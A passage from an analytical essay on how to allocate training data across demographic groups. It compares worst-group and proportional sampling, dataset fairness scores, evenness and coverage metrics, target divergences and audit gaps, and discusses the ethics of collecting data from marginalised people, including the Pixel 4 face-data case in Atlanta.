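| Improvement | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The model for people of African descent is better from the start and improves about twice as much. This is the opposite of the real pattern because Cai and colleagues built the simulated disease from variants that are more common in the African population. The numbers are therefore no guide to which group real studies should recruit.

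Worst-group sampling can waste a budget. In this example, people of European descent have the lower score at every sample size, so the rule spends the entire remaining budget of 4,000 pairs on them. Their score rises by less than 0.29, and the last pairs add almost nothing. The score for people of African descent stays at 1.69, although spending the same budget on them could have raised it by several tenths. A strict supporter of maximin would accept this, but few people would run a study that way after seeing that the later purchases no longer helped anyone.

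Proportional allocation, based on the US census, also gave up a lot of benefit for people of African descent in return for a modest gain for people of European descent. When the adaptive algorithm weighted each group's score by the group's size in the population, it bought more African data than proportional allocation did and achieved a higher average benefit across the whole population. With equal weights, it bought even more African data. Raising the weight on African descent to 1.5 changed little, because by then more data could improve that group's score only slightly.

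The estimated slopes were noisy even in this simple setting. The algorithm fitted a straight line through each group's last five results, then drew a slope at random from the range consistent with the fit. It therefore bought some extra data by chance for groups with uncertain slopes, which provides the exploration that a purely greedy rule lacks.

### A trial with phone-location data

A more recent application predicts which places phone users will visit. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied records from about 4.9 million users in Texas, which a location-analytics firm gathered through mobile apps. They counted a prediction as correct if the user visited any of the model's top 20 places within a week. Estimated accuracy was 39.0% for White users, 35.5% for Hispanic users, 34.6% for Asian users and 33.5% for Black users.

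Kumar and colleagues then simulated collecting data in one county, 1,000 users at a time. Their rule gives each user in a group a chance of selection proportional to

(accuracy on the group × (users from the group so far + 1))^(−β)

With β = 0, every user has the same chance of being selected, so the training set has roughly the same demographic mix as the county. A large β favours groups with low accuracy and few users. The results below are for a model based on the network of users and the places they visit.

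| Group | Accuracy with β = 0 | Accuracy with β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Hispanic | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| Black | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| Asian | 45.0% | 47.4% |
| All users | 50.1% | 50.5% |

The sum of the differences between all pairs of groups fell by 37%, from 25.2 to 15.8 points, and overall accuracy did not drop. With a second type of model, the sum fell only from 21.2 to 19.6.

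It is unclear how much of this comes from adapting to the results. When β is large, the rule keeps picking the group with the smallest product of accuracy and number of users, which pushes the products towards the same value. With the accuracies in the last column, that would give each group between 23% and 26% of the users, if enough were available. These shares are nearly equal, so the experiment may mostly show that equal shares were better than the county's own mix.

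The groups are also only stand-ins for racial groups, because nobody had recorded the users' race. Kumar and colleagues sorted users into four clusters by their movements and matched the sizes of the clusters to census figures. A smaller gap between clusters is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that actual Black or Asian residents would get better predictions.

### Who supplies the extra data

In that simulation, choosing another user meant selecting an existing record. A developer who has to collect new data must get it from people, often members of a group that institutions already watch closely or serve badly. The main moral objection to giving such a group a larger share of the training data is that its members must bear the burden of fixing a model that other people built.

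In 2019, Google used contractors from Randstad, a staffing firm, to collect images of more varied faces for the face-unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* quotes an email in which two executives describe the goal as a feature that is fair and secure "across different skin tones and face shapes".

*Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019) summarizes the New York Daily News's findings. The contractors offered Black people $5 gift cards to answer a survey and play a "selfie game", with tasks such as following a dot on a phone screen, while the phone captured images of their faces. Many said later that they had not known the disclaimers they signed allowed this. The contractors approached students and homeless people, and some contractors told the newspaper that Google managers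 had directed them to homeless people as "the least likely to say anything to the media".

Google temporarily suspended the project and said it was investigating Randstad for breaking its rules on transparency and consent. Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, demanded an explanation. In a letter quoted in TheGrio's *Black homeless people in Atlanta targeted to improve Google’s facial-recognition software* (2019), she called the possible exploitation of vulnerable residents for commercial gain "profoundly alarming".

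Another problem, besides the deception, was that a homeless person in Atlanta who supplied a face may never own a Pixel 4. The argument for a larger share is that a group gets better service in return for its data, but here the benefit goes to Google and to darker-skinned people who can afford the phone. Error rates for each group don't show this transfer, because the person who supplied the face and the person who unlocks the phone belong to the same group.

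One reply is that collection is acceptable if people give informed consent. They would have to know that the phone is recording them, what the images are for and who will keep them, and be free to refuse. The selfie game would fail this test even though people signed a form. So would the collection of a million faces that, as Kahn reports, IBM took from Flickr and other public websites without asking anyone in the pictures. Requiring consent also limits how closely a developer can follow an allocation rule. If the developer calculates from a pilot that it should recruit 5,000 people from a group and only 2,000 agree, it has to accept 2,000, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

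Another option is to pay for the data, which is fairer than asking for it for nothing, but the money has to reach the person the data describes. Tae and Whang bought some of their face images through Amazon's crowdsourcing service for 4 cents each, and the money went to the worker who found the picture online, not to the person in it. Higher payments can also make it harder for people who badly need the money to refuse.

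Another problem with any rule for getting the most improvement per dollar is that a developer following it will buy more data from a poor group if people in that group accept lower payments. When a group's error has the form σ²/n, halving the price of its examples increases the best number to buy by about 41% relative to the other groups. A developer can avoid this by paying everyone the same decent rate, even if some would accept less.

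A third reply is to give the group control over the data. Its representatives could decide what a developer may collect, who may use it and when the developer must delete it, and could set conditions such as no sales to the police. Then the people who carry the burden would also decide whether the result was worth it. This seems workable for a patients' association or a small town. It is much harder for "people with darker skin", who have no membership list and no one entitled to speak for all of them. Representatives may also overlook members as marginal as the homeless people in Atlanta.

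Finally, a developer can include the burden in the budget. Cai and colleagues note that a budget can include time and effort as well as money, and it could include lost privacy in the same way. In the version without a floor, suppose that each example from group A counts as 2 units because of the burden on the person who supplies it, while each example from B counts as 1. With a budget of 1,000 units, average error is now lowest with about 340 examples from A and 320 from B, instead of 600 and 400. A supplies far fewer examples, but its error rises from 0.15 to 0.26.

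If the burden of providing data counts against collecting it, the group that bears more of that burden can end up with a worse model. It may be better to spend money on reducing the burden, for example by shortening sessions or storing less information about each person. Some wrongs shouldn't be weighed against accuracy, since no improvement in accuracy would make it acceptable to trick people into providing images of their faces.

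The burden is hardest to justify when the data won't help. A developer who keeps sampling the worst-served group after its error has stopped falling is asking people to give something up without benefit. Developers therefore have a moral as well as a financial reason to check first whether the error is still falling. More data can even do harm if the labels are biased. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which are a poor guide to who commits crimes where policing is racially biased.

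Cai and colleagues accept that a developer sometimes should not expand the dataset, for example when the data are records of people's dealings with the police, or when privacy matters more than accuracy or fairness. They suggest trying synthetic data or a different kind of model instead, though synthetic faces have so far done little to make face recognition fairer. If neither works, the developer can choose not to use the model on people it serves badly.

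## Dataset fairness scores that reward equal counts

Many developers never collect data themselves and instead download datasets that others released, often years earlier and for other purposes. At that stage they have no model whose errors they could compare across groups, so a score that needs only the dataset is attractive. A developer can use it to choose between datasets before training a model, and a publisher can use it to find missing groups while there is still time to recruit people from them. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) suggests putting such information on a dataset's "nutritional label".

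Without a model, most of these scores rely on counting people, and they are highest when every group has the same count.

### How the score works

Mittal and colleagues proposed one such score in a 2023 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the work in 2024. In the preprint, the score covers gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone, and combines three quantities.

- Inclusivity (r) is the fraction of the listed subgroups that appear in the dataset at all. The lists contain three genders, ten age bands, nine ethnic groups (two of them "mixed-race" and "other") and six skin tones.
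- Diversity (v) measures how evenly the examples are spread over the subgroups that do appear. If there are k of them and p is the share of each, v = −(sum of p × ln p) ÷ ln k. The top part is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the subgroup of a randomly chosen example. Its maximum is ln k, so v is 1 when the shares are equal and close to 0 when one subgroup supplies nearly everything.
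- The label score (l) is 1 if people reported their own demographic details, 0.67 if a classifier assigned them and 0.33 if human annotators judged them from the pictures. A medical dataset gets 1 if a medical professional provided or checked the annotations, and 0 otherwise.

The fairness score is then

F = r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + r₃v₃ + r₄v₄ + l

with one product for each attribute, so the maximum is 5.

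A face dataset with equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian people, equal numbers of men and women, and labels from human annotators scores only 1.44 out of 5. Its diversity is 1 for both ethnicity and gender because the groups it contains are equal in size. But it contains only four of the nine listed ethnic groups and two of the three genders, so it scores 4/9 for ethnicity and 2/3 for gender. The labels add 0.33, and it gets nothing for age or skin tone, which it doesn't record.

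Multiplying inclusivity by diversity means that adding a few photographs can raise the score substantially. Suppose each of the four ethnic groups has 1,000 photographs, and the publisher adds one photograph from each of the five missing groups. Inclusivity rises from 4/9 to 1 and diversity falls from 1 to 0.64, so the ethnicity score rises from 0.44 to 0.64, even though a model won't learn much about five groups from five photographs.

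For gender, the effect goes the other way. A dataset of 500 men and 500 women scores 0.67. Adding one person of another gender lowers the score to 0.64, and the publisher has to recruit eight such people in total to raise it above 0.67.

The label score also strongly affects the fairness score. Replacing human annotators with a classifier adds 0.34 points, while changing an 80/20 split between men and women to 50/50 adds only 0.19. Mittal and colleagues prefer classifiers because they are more consistent, but a classifier can be consistently wrong about one group.

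### Scores for sixty datasets

Mittal and colleagues scored 52 face datasets and eight collections of chest X-rays. The average score was 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.64, and 91% of the datasets scored 2 or less. The table shows some of the scores.

| Dataset | Attributes recorded | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | ethnicity, gender, age | 2.71 |
| FairFace | ethnicity, gender, age | 2.54 |
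| Casual Conversations | skin tone, gender, age | 1.56 |
| CheXpert | gender, age | 1.53 |
| CelebA | skin tone, gender, age | 1.23 |
| BUPT-Globalface | ethnicity | 0.36 |
| BUPT-Balancedface | ethnicity | 0.33 |
| Caltech 10K Web Faces | none | 0.00 |

UTKFace has the highest score of the 60 datasets. The average is low partly because the maximum is hard to reach. None of the face datasets recorded both ethnicity and skin tone, so the most any could score was 4. The limit is 3.67 for a dataset that includes only men and women, and 2.67 for a chest X-ray collection that records only gender and age.

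A dataset can score zero for fairness because it lacks demographic labels, even if its groups are balanced. Caltech 10K Web Faces, for example, has no labels from which to calculate each group's share. Publishing them would raise its fairness score but lower its privacy score, because Mittal and colleagues deduct a privacy point when a dataset includes sensitive attributes. They call this the fairness-privacy paradox and suggest that publishers could release totals for each group instead of a label for each person.

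The reported score for BUPT-Balancedface is puzzlingly low. Its four groups are equally large, so the formula should give it 0.44 for ethnicity and at least 0.33 more for its labels, but the reported total is 0.33, which is what it would get for the labels alone. Perhaps the ethnicity counts were not available when Mittal and colleagues scored it. The published scores make this deliberately balanced dataset look slightly less fair than its less balanced companion, BUPT-Globalface.

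The scores may also use different units. Mittal and colleagues count images where possible and people otherwise, and they acknowledge that their score doesn't account for duplicate images. Equal counts of people aren't a reliable measure either, since Neto and colleagues found that accuracy on African faces depended on which 3,500 African people they kept in the training set.

### When a better allocation scores worse

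Mittal and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation: "we do not comment on equity vs equality in the distribution of images". They add that unequal numbers may be desirable when one group is harder to process and needs more data to reach the same performance. But their formula favors equality, because any move away from equal shares lowers the diversity score.

The table shows the effect for the earlier example of 1,000 training examples divided between a harder group A and an easier group B.

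| Share from A | Diversity | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (proportional) | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.0125 |
| 50% (equal) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 60% (population-optimal) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 90% (equal-error) | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The allocation that equalizes the errors has the lowest diversity in the table. A developer who chose it to treat the groups fairly would get a lower fairness score than one who matched the population's proportions. The population-optimal allocation loses only 0.03, so the score hardly discourages moderate adjustments.

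Taking 90% of the examples from A makes B's error five times as high as with equal shares, which is a good reason to avoid that split. But the low score has nothing to do with B's error, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares and not on which group gets which. Diversity is 0.72 whether 20% or 80% of the examples come from A, even though A's error is four times as high with 20%.

The same thing happens with real faces. Two of the training sets that Gwilliam and colleagues tested, one 60% African and the other 60% Caucasian, have a diversity score of 0.80, but the variance between groups was more than twice as high with the mostly Caucasian set. The mostly African set also did better than the equally split set, which has a diversity score of 1.

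The group with the most examples does not always get the best results. When Bhosale and colleagues tested models that write chest X-ray reports, performance was almost always best for Black patients, who had less than half as many images as White patients. In a second dataset, PadChest, no model did best on people over 65, although they were by far the largest age group.

### Other ways to measure evenness

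Ecologists have long faced a similar problem in summarizing how many species live in a place and how evenly the animals are divided among them. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, collected measures from ecology and information theory and applied them to 20 datasets for recognizing facial expressions. The table shows five of these measures for three invented datasets of four groups each.

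| Measure | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 33%, 33%, 33%, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness (number of groups present) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shannon evenness | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Effective number of groups | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Largest share (Berger–Parker index) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Smallest share ÷ largest share | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Shannon evenness has the same formula as diversity in the score from Mittal and colleagues. The effective number of groups is the number of equally large groups that would have the same entropy. It equals e raised to the power of the entropy, but is easier to interpret. For example, the third dataset is about as varied as one with three equal groups.

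Most of the measures rate the third dataset as more even than the second. The ratio in the last row rates the second as more even, because it compares only the smallest and largest groups. Which ranking is more useful depends on the size of the dataset. A 1% share is ten photographs out of 1,000, which is very little, but 10,000 out of a million may be plenty.

The measures mostly agreed on the 20 real datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 when richness and the ratio are excluded. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar recommend reporting the effective number of groups together with Shannon evenness.

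Evenness scores can be misleading or undefined when a dataset contains only one group. JAFFE, a collection of facial expressions posed by Japanese women, includes only one gender. Its Shannon evenness for gender is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, while its ratio of smallest to largest share is a perfect 1 because the same group is both. The effective number of groups gives the sensible answer of 1.

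All these measures except richness give their best score when the shares are equal, and none of them changes if two groups swap shares, so choosing a different one doesn't solve the problem with harder groups. To solve it, a measure would have to compare the shares with a target other than equality, chosen for a purpose.

### Equal totals with unequal labels

A dataset can also be balanced overall but pair one group too often with one label. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar call this stereotypical bias, as opposed to representational bias, which is imbalance in the groups' overall shares. Many facial expression datasets, for example, have too many women among the happy faces and too few among the angry ones.

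They compared the effects of the two by training networks on subsets of about 117,000 images each from AffectNet, a large expression dataset. First, they varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in every category at once. This had a fairly weak effect on recall for each expression. Recall changed most for angry women, and was about 20% higher at one extreme than at the other. In most other categories, recall changed by less than 10%, mainly when one gender was almost or entirely absent.

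They then changed only the share of women among the happy faces and kept the other categories balanced. Recall for happy women was below 0.4 when the training data included none, and above 0.85 when women made up at least 10% of the happy faces. The data without happy women still included plenty of women with other expressions, so the network could treat a female face as evidence against happiness.

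The effective number of groups would rank these two datasets in the wrong order. A little under half of the images show happy faces, so the dataset without happy women is still about 27% female and has an effective number of 1.8. The dataset with no women has an effective number of 1, yet it harmed recognition of happy women much less.

A measure of association between group and label, such as Cramér's V, can detect the problem. Cramér's V is 0 when every category has the same mix of groups and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. It was 0 throughout the first experiment and above 0.5 at the extremes of the second. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that covered race as well as gender, again found that stereotypical bias carried over to models more strongly than bias from unequal overall shares. It cautions that the usual measures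 of model bias may be less sensitive to the harm from unequal shares.

### Minimum counts

Scoring each attribute separately can hide missing combinations. A dataset of 500 darker-skinned men and 500 lighter-skinned women has equal numbers by gender and by skin tone, so its diversity score is 1 for both. But it contains no darker-skinned women, the group with the highest error rates in *Gender Shades*.

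Coverage sets a minimum count for combinations of attributes. Asudeh and colleagues define a combination such as "widowed and Hispanic" as covered if at least τ people in the dataset match it, where the user chooses τ. If a combination is uncovered, so is every narrower one within it, such as "widowed, Hispanic and female". Their method reports only the broadest uncovered combinations to keep the list short.

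They applied it to COMPAS, a set of records on 6,889 people used to study predictions of reoffending in the United States. With τ = 10, each category of sex, age, race and marital status was covered on its own. But the dataset had 65 broadest uncovered combinations, 19 of which involved only two attributes. It included just two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times, so a model could easily learn to treat widowed Hispanic people as dangerous.

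An expert still has to review the list, because some gaps don't matter. For example, few teenagers hold graduate degrees. The method can then propose a small set of people to recruit by choosing those who fill several gaps at once.

Asudeh and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap helps. They held back 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in COMPAS for testing and added the others to the training data 20 at a time. With none in the training data, a decision tree classified fewer than half of the 20 test cases correctly. Accuracy improved as they added more, with smaller gains after about 40. With only 20 test cases, each one changes accuracy by five percentage points, so the experiment supports the general pattern better than the figure of 40.

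Overall accuracy was 76% in every version, so a developer looking only at that figure would not have noticed the problem. Similarly, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that, in one case, removing the minority group's training data lowered a model's overall balanced accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.76.

The harm also varied by group. Without any training records from the "other races" category, accuracy was 39% for women in that category and 59% for men. Asudeh and colleagues suggest that the men were more similar to the rest of the training data, which is another example of transfer.

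Coverage doesn't reward equal counts. With a threshold of 30, all five allocations in the table for groups A and B pass, including the equal-error one. Coverage therefore allows giving a harder group more data, but doesn't reward it. The result is the same whether the error on A is 0.45 or 0.10.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Asudeh and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30, and advice from survey research to include 20 to 50 people from each minor subgroup. Those figures come from estimating averages in surveys. They seem reasonable for a small decision tree with four inputs, but a face recognition model may need thousands of photographs. The right threshold for an easy group can also be far too low for a harder one.

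### Equal counts as a default

Despite these problems, equal counts have advantages as a default. They are simple and easy for outsiders to check, and unlike shares based on learning curves, they don't change when a new model comes out.

Equal counts also keep a dataset useful for more purposes. From 1,000 photographs of each of two groups, a developer can build a training set of 1,250 with an 80/20 split in favour of either group. If the publisher had released 1,600 photographs of one group and 400 of the other, a developer who needed 80% from the smaller group could use only 500 of the 2,000.

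Proportional shares, Neyman's default for surveys, are the obvious alternative to equal counts, but they require a definite population, such as a survey has. The publisher of a public face dataset has no single set of population shares to match, because the dataset may be used to train face recognition for a phone sold worldwide or for a door lock in Nairobi.

There is also some direct evidence that more even data can help. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) combined images from FairFace, UTKFace and other collections into BalancedFace, a dataset designed to have equal shares across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They then trained the same type of gender classifier on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of women whom each classifier classified as women.

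| Women | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on FairFace | Trained on BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Black | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| East Asian | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Indian | 76.0% | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5% | 80.7% | 79.0% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served women was 33.2 points with UTKFace, 19.5 with FairFace and 8.9 with BalancedFace. About two thirds of the reduction from FairFace to BalancedFace came from better results for Black women, and one third came from worse results for East Asian women. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with BalancedFace. UTKFace had the largest gap even though Mittal and colleagues gave it their highest fairness score.

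The comparison has a serious weakness, however. Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset into training and test images, so the three classifiers were tested on different images. Some of the improvement could be because the photographs of Black women in the BalancedFace test set were easier to classify.

Perhaps the best argument for equal counts is that a publisher may not know which group is harder. Suppose it has room for 1,000 examples and knows that one of two groups has an error of 90/n and the other 10/n, where n is the number of examples from that group, but not which is which. With equal shares, the worst-group error is 0.18 either way. If the publisher guesses and gives one group 60%, the worst-group error is 0.15 if the guess is right and 0.225 if it is wrong, an average of about 0.19. If it gives one group 90%, the worst-group error is 0.10 or 0.90. Equal shares give the lowest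 average and the lowest maximum for the worst-group error.

This argument gets weaker as the publisher learns more about which group is harder. If the first group is 80% likely to be the harder one, giving it two thirds of the examples minimizes the expected worst-group error. The expected error falls from 0.18 to 0.16, but the diversity score also falls, from 1 to 0.92.

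## Judging a dataset against a stated purpose

An assessor has to know what a dataset is for to tell whether its unequal shares are justified or the result of neglect. The assessor can then measure how far the shares are from a target chosen for that purpose, or how far the dataset's results are from the best achievable with the same budget. A third option is to publish the evidence on each group without an overall score.

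### Distance from a declared target

Suppose a builder declares a target share tₖ for each group k, and the finished dataset has shares sₖ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the shares are from the target:

D = sum over groups of sₖ × log₂(sₖ/tₖ)

The logarithm is 1 for a group with twice its target share, 0 for a group on target, and −1 for a group with half its target share. The formula averages these values over all records in the dataset. The result, in bits, is 0 if every share is on target and positive otherwise.

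Suppose a dataset has equal numbers from groups A and B, but the target is 90% A and 10% B. The base-2 logarithm of each group's actual share divided by its target share is −0.85 for A (0.5/0.9) and 2.32 for B (0.5/0.1). The average of the two, 0.74 bits, is the dataset's distance from the target. The same dataset is 0.03 bits from a target of 60% A and 40% B.

In the earlier two-group example, the 60/40 split gives the lowest average error and the 90/10 split gives both groups the same error. The table shows how far five invented datasets are from each of these splits.

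| Share from A | Distance from 60/40 (bits) | Distance from 90/10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.48 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0 |

The 20% and 80% datasets are far apart here, although they have the same diversity score under Mittal and colleagues' formula. With two groups, that score is one minus the distance from a target that is always 50/50.

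Swapping the roles of s and t changes the distance. In the original order, a dataset with no one from group B is only 0.15 bits from the 90/10 target, so it scores better than the equal dataset, because a group with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. In the swapped order, the equal dataset is 0.53 bits away, and the distance is infinite whenever the dataset is missing a group that the target includes, which makes this order safer for anyone worried about missing groups.

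In either direction, the measure does not depend on the size of the dataset, so ten records split 6 to 4 match the 60/40 target exactly. It also does not measure how the shares affect people. The datasets with 20% and 90% from A both lead to an average error of 0.10, but the first is 0.48 bits from the 60/40 target and the second is 0.33.

### The audit gap

Cai and colleagues propose a measure based on results instead of shares. An auditor chooses an aim, such as a low average error, and calculates

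audit gap = the best value of the aim on the same budget − the value with the builder's allocation

For errors, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. The table applies this definition to the two-group example without an error floor, with 1,000 examples in total. Cai and colleagues did not study this example, so these figures are also new calculations.

| Examples from A, B | Gap in average error | Gap in worst-group error |
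|---|---|---|
| 200, 800 | 0.050 | 0.35 |
| 500, 500 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 600, 400 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 800, 200 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 900, 100 | 0.050 | 0 |

Equal allocation is almost ideal for an auditor who cares about average error, but it falls 0.08 short of the best result for one who cares about the worst-served group. A split of 800 and 200 minimizes the larger of the two shortfalls.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a large gap means the builder's priorities differ from the auditor's, but their deforestation example shows that following a simple counting rule can also produce one. If the auditor puts extra weight on country 4, the best possible weighted average is 22.1. Equal allocation reaches 18.9 and proportional allocation 18.3, which leaves gaps of 3.2 and 3.8. A builder who weighted all four countries equally and found the best allocation for that aim would have a gap of only about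 0.3. That builder has different priorities from the auditor, yet does much better than builders who followed a counting rule and who may have shared the auditor's priorities. An auditor who finds a large gap therefore has good reason to ask the builder for an explanation, but can't infer the builder's motive from the gap alone.

A dataset with a gap of zero can still produce too much error to be usable. With 300 examples from A and 200 from B, the split is the best possible for 500 examples, but the average error is 0.10, twice what it would be with 1,000. On the other hand, errors that no allocation could have prevented don't count against the builder. If poor measurements give group A an error floor of 0.12, average error rises by 0.024 whatever the split, and the gap in average error stays the same. An auditor should therefore publish the errors as well as the gap.

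A fair comparison includes only allocations that the builder could have obtained, which excludes any that need more people from a group than consented to take part. The auditor also needs to know what the data cost and how each group's error changes with more data. Measuring that change usually requires training the model many times.

### Reporting the evidence separately

An assessor can avoid combining different kinds of evidence by reporting each one for every group. A short report on an invented dataset might look like this:

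| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 500 | 500 |
| Outcome labels that a second expert changed | 4% | 5% |
| Error after training on 250 examples from each group | 36% | 4% |
| Error after training on all 500 from each group | 18% | 2% |

The counts are equal and the labels are about equally reliable, but the error on group A is nine times as high. That error halved when the data doubled, so collecting more from A should help. If it had fallen only from 19% to 18%, that would have suggested that more data wouldn't help much. Measures of diversity or distance from a target couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

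Publishers can model this kind of report on the "datasheets for datasets" proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) describes these as records of a dataset's provenance, composition, collection methods and intended uses. Mittal and colleagues recommend an expanded datasheet alongside their score.

The most detailed guidance for health data comes from an international project called STANDING Together. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project reached its 29 recommendations through three rounds of online voting, followed by a two-day meeting. The first round had 194 participants and the last had 71. At the meeting, 26 people, including patients, clinicians and regulators, discussed and voted on each item.

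During this work it became clear that people can say what counts as bias in a dataset only when they know how someone will use it. The project therefore wrote 18 recommendations for those who create datasets and 11 for those who use them. Creators should, among other things:

- list the groups in the dataset, and any that are missing, with the reasons;
- explain how they recorded people's attributes and whether they merged any categories;
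- give the proportion of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say";
- report whether missing data, measurement errors or biased labels affect some groups more than others.

Users of a dataset should decide in advance which groups the system might harm or perform worse for. They should then say whether the data represent the people the system is for, report performance and its uncertainty for each group, and explain how the dataset's purpose differs from their own.

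None of the 29 recommendations sets a required share for any group, so a developer can have very few records from one group and still comply by saying so, explaining why and planning for the risk. This allows unequal shares when there is a good reason for them, but it also allows a bad dataset if it is well documented. Regulators and others told the project that they found it hard to decide on a minimum standard for acceptable practice, and the recommendations don't set one. Alderman and colleagues want users to answer each item with a reflective statement instead of a yes or no.

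The recommendations also don't ask for learning curves. Performance figures for each group will show that the model does worse on group A, but not whether more data would help. Reporting each group's error at two or three training set sizes would be useful, though it would require some extra training.

Separate reports take time to write and to read. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, warn that following STANDING Together in full could be expensive for health systems that are already short of money, and that few tools exist to help. They report that regulators in Britain and Australia have acknowledged the recommendations, but that adoption still needs work. A single number is most useful to someone choosing among 60 face datasets, because it is quicker to compare than 60 sets of 18 answers.

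### When the model or the use changes

How hard a group is to learn from depends on the model, so a target based on one model may be wrong for the next. Suppose the 60/40 target came from a model with errors of 90/n_A on group A and 10/n_B on group B, and a better model reduces the error on A to 10/n_A. The best share for A then falls to a third, so a dataset that exactly meets its declared 60/40 target no longer has the best split.

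The added error is small if the target was moderate. With the new model and 1,000 examples, the best possible average error is 0.018. The 60/40 dataset has an average error of 0.023, and a 90/10 dataset has one of 0.082. A builder who expects people to use the data for many years therefore has a reason to avoid extreme shares, even if today's learning curves support them.

To recalculate the audit gap for a new model, an auditor has to estimate the learning curves again. Separate reports stay useful longer because the counts and label checks remain valid and only the learning curves become outdated. The report should therefore name the model and task used to estimate the curves.

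Many datasets also have more than one use. A collection of chest X-rays might help train a pneumonia detector for one hospital and a fracture detector in another country, where the population differs and so do the groups that are hard to predict accurately. Cai and colleagues accept that simple rules, such as a minimum number from each group, are often useful when later uses are varied or unclear. They also suggest that a builder's aim could include the data's value for training future models, though they don't say how to estimate that value.

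A publisher could calculate the distance from several plausible targets, or the audit gap for several uses, and report the worst result. This works if the list of uses is short and realistic, since every dataset will do badly on something if the list is too long. STANDING Together's division of labour seems more practical for a general-purpose dataset. The creator describes what the dataset contains, and each user has to justify using it for a particular purpose.

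### What a target has to justify

A company with a dataset that is 95% group A and 5% group B can declare a 95/5 target and report a distance of zero from it. The company might justify the target by saying that 95% of its customers belong to A, but B's share may be small because the company's last product worked badly for that group. In that case, the company would be using an earlier failure to justify collecting little data from B.

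*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in the characters that language models invent, and its questions about targets are also useful for training data. The researchers asked each of six models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split between the sexes would be 50%. The characters alone can't show which of these figures, if any, is the right comparison.

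According to Zheng and colleagues, anyone who wants to use a target as a standard has to settle four matters:

- what the shares describe, what the assessment is for, and what counts as one unit;
- whose representation counts, and why;
- how to divide the shares among those people;
- which categories and data sources supply the actual numbers.

They choose a country's residents as the reference group for characters a model invents there. They reject current chief executives as the default because unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination partly determine who is in that group. Matching it would make sense for a simulation of the existing workforce, but someone would have to state and defend that aim. The same reasoning applies to the company that uses its current customers as a target. The 95% figure may be accurate but still a poor guide to whom the next product should serve.

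Giving every resident equal weight leads to population shares. A drawback of giving every category an equal share instead is that the result depends on how the categories are drawn. Suppose a target gives White, Black and Asian people a third each. If the builder splits "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian and gives all four categories equal shares, the total for Asian people rises from 33% to 50%, even though the population hasn't changed.

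Zheng and colleagues measured how much the choice of target matters, using 51,840 generated characters across six roles and 12 places. They scored the characters with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that runs from 0 to 1. With targets based on residents, the six models' average scores for race, religion and sexual orientation were between 0.51 and 0.61. Switching to equal shares for each category changed the scores for individual combinations of role and place by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, raising some and lowering others, even though the characters were the same.

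A training set is a means to an accurate model, so a developer can check whether a target for group shares leads to the promised results. If a company says that 5% is enough for group B, it can show the model's error on B. Zheng and colleagues can't test a target for invented characters by counting mistakes, because no invented character is a wrong answer. The population shares they favour are also a weaker guide for training data, since a group that is small or hard to model may need more than its population share to get good results. The developer still has to defend the aim, such as the lowest average error or a minimum standard for every group.

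A target is harder to use as an excuse if the builder publishes it, with the reasons for it, before collecting the data. The audit gap also helps, because the auditor chooses the aim and the builder can't get a better result by declaring a convenient one. An auditor can also be biased, so the auditor's aim must be justified too.

Yalta and Yalta propose that regulators set upper and lower limits on how much each category of data may contribute to training, while developers choose freely within them. Their categories are types of data, such as data from a particular kind of source, but a regulator could set limits for demographic groups in the same way. A lower limit would stop a developer from declaring a target close to zero. But the limits would have to change with the task and the model. Cai and colleagues warn lawmakers against writing rigid sampling rules into guidelines that ignore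 how the data affect performance, and fixed limits could become such rules.

### Missing and coarse group labels

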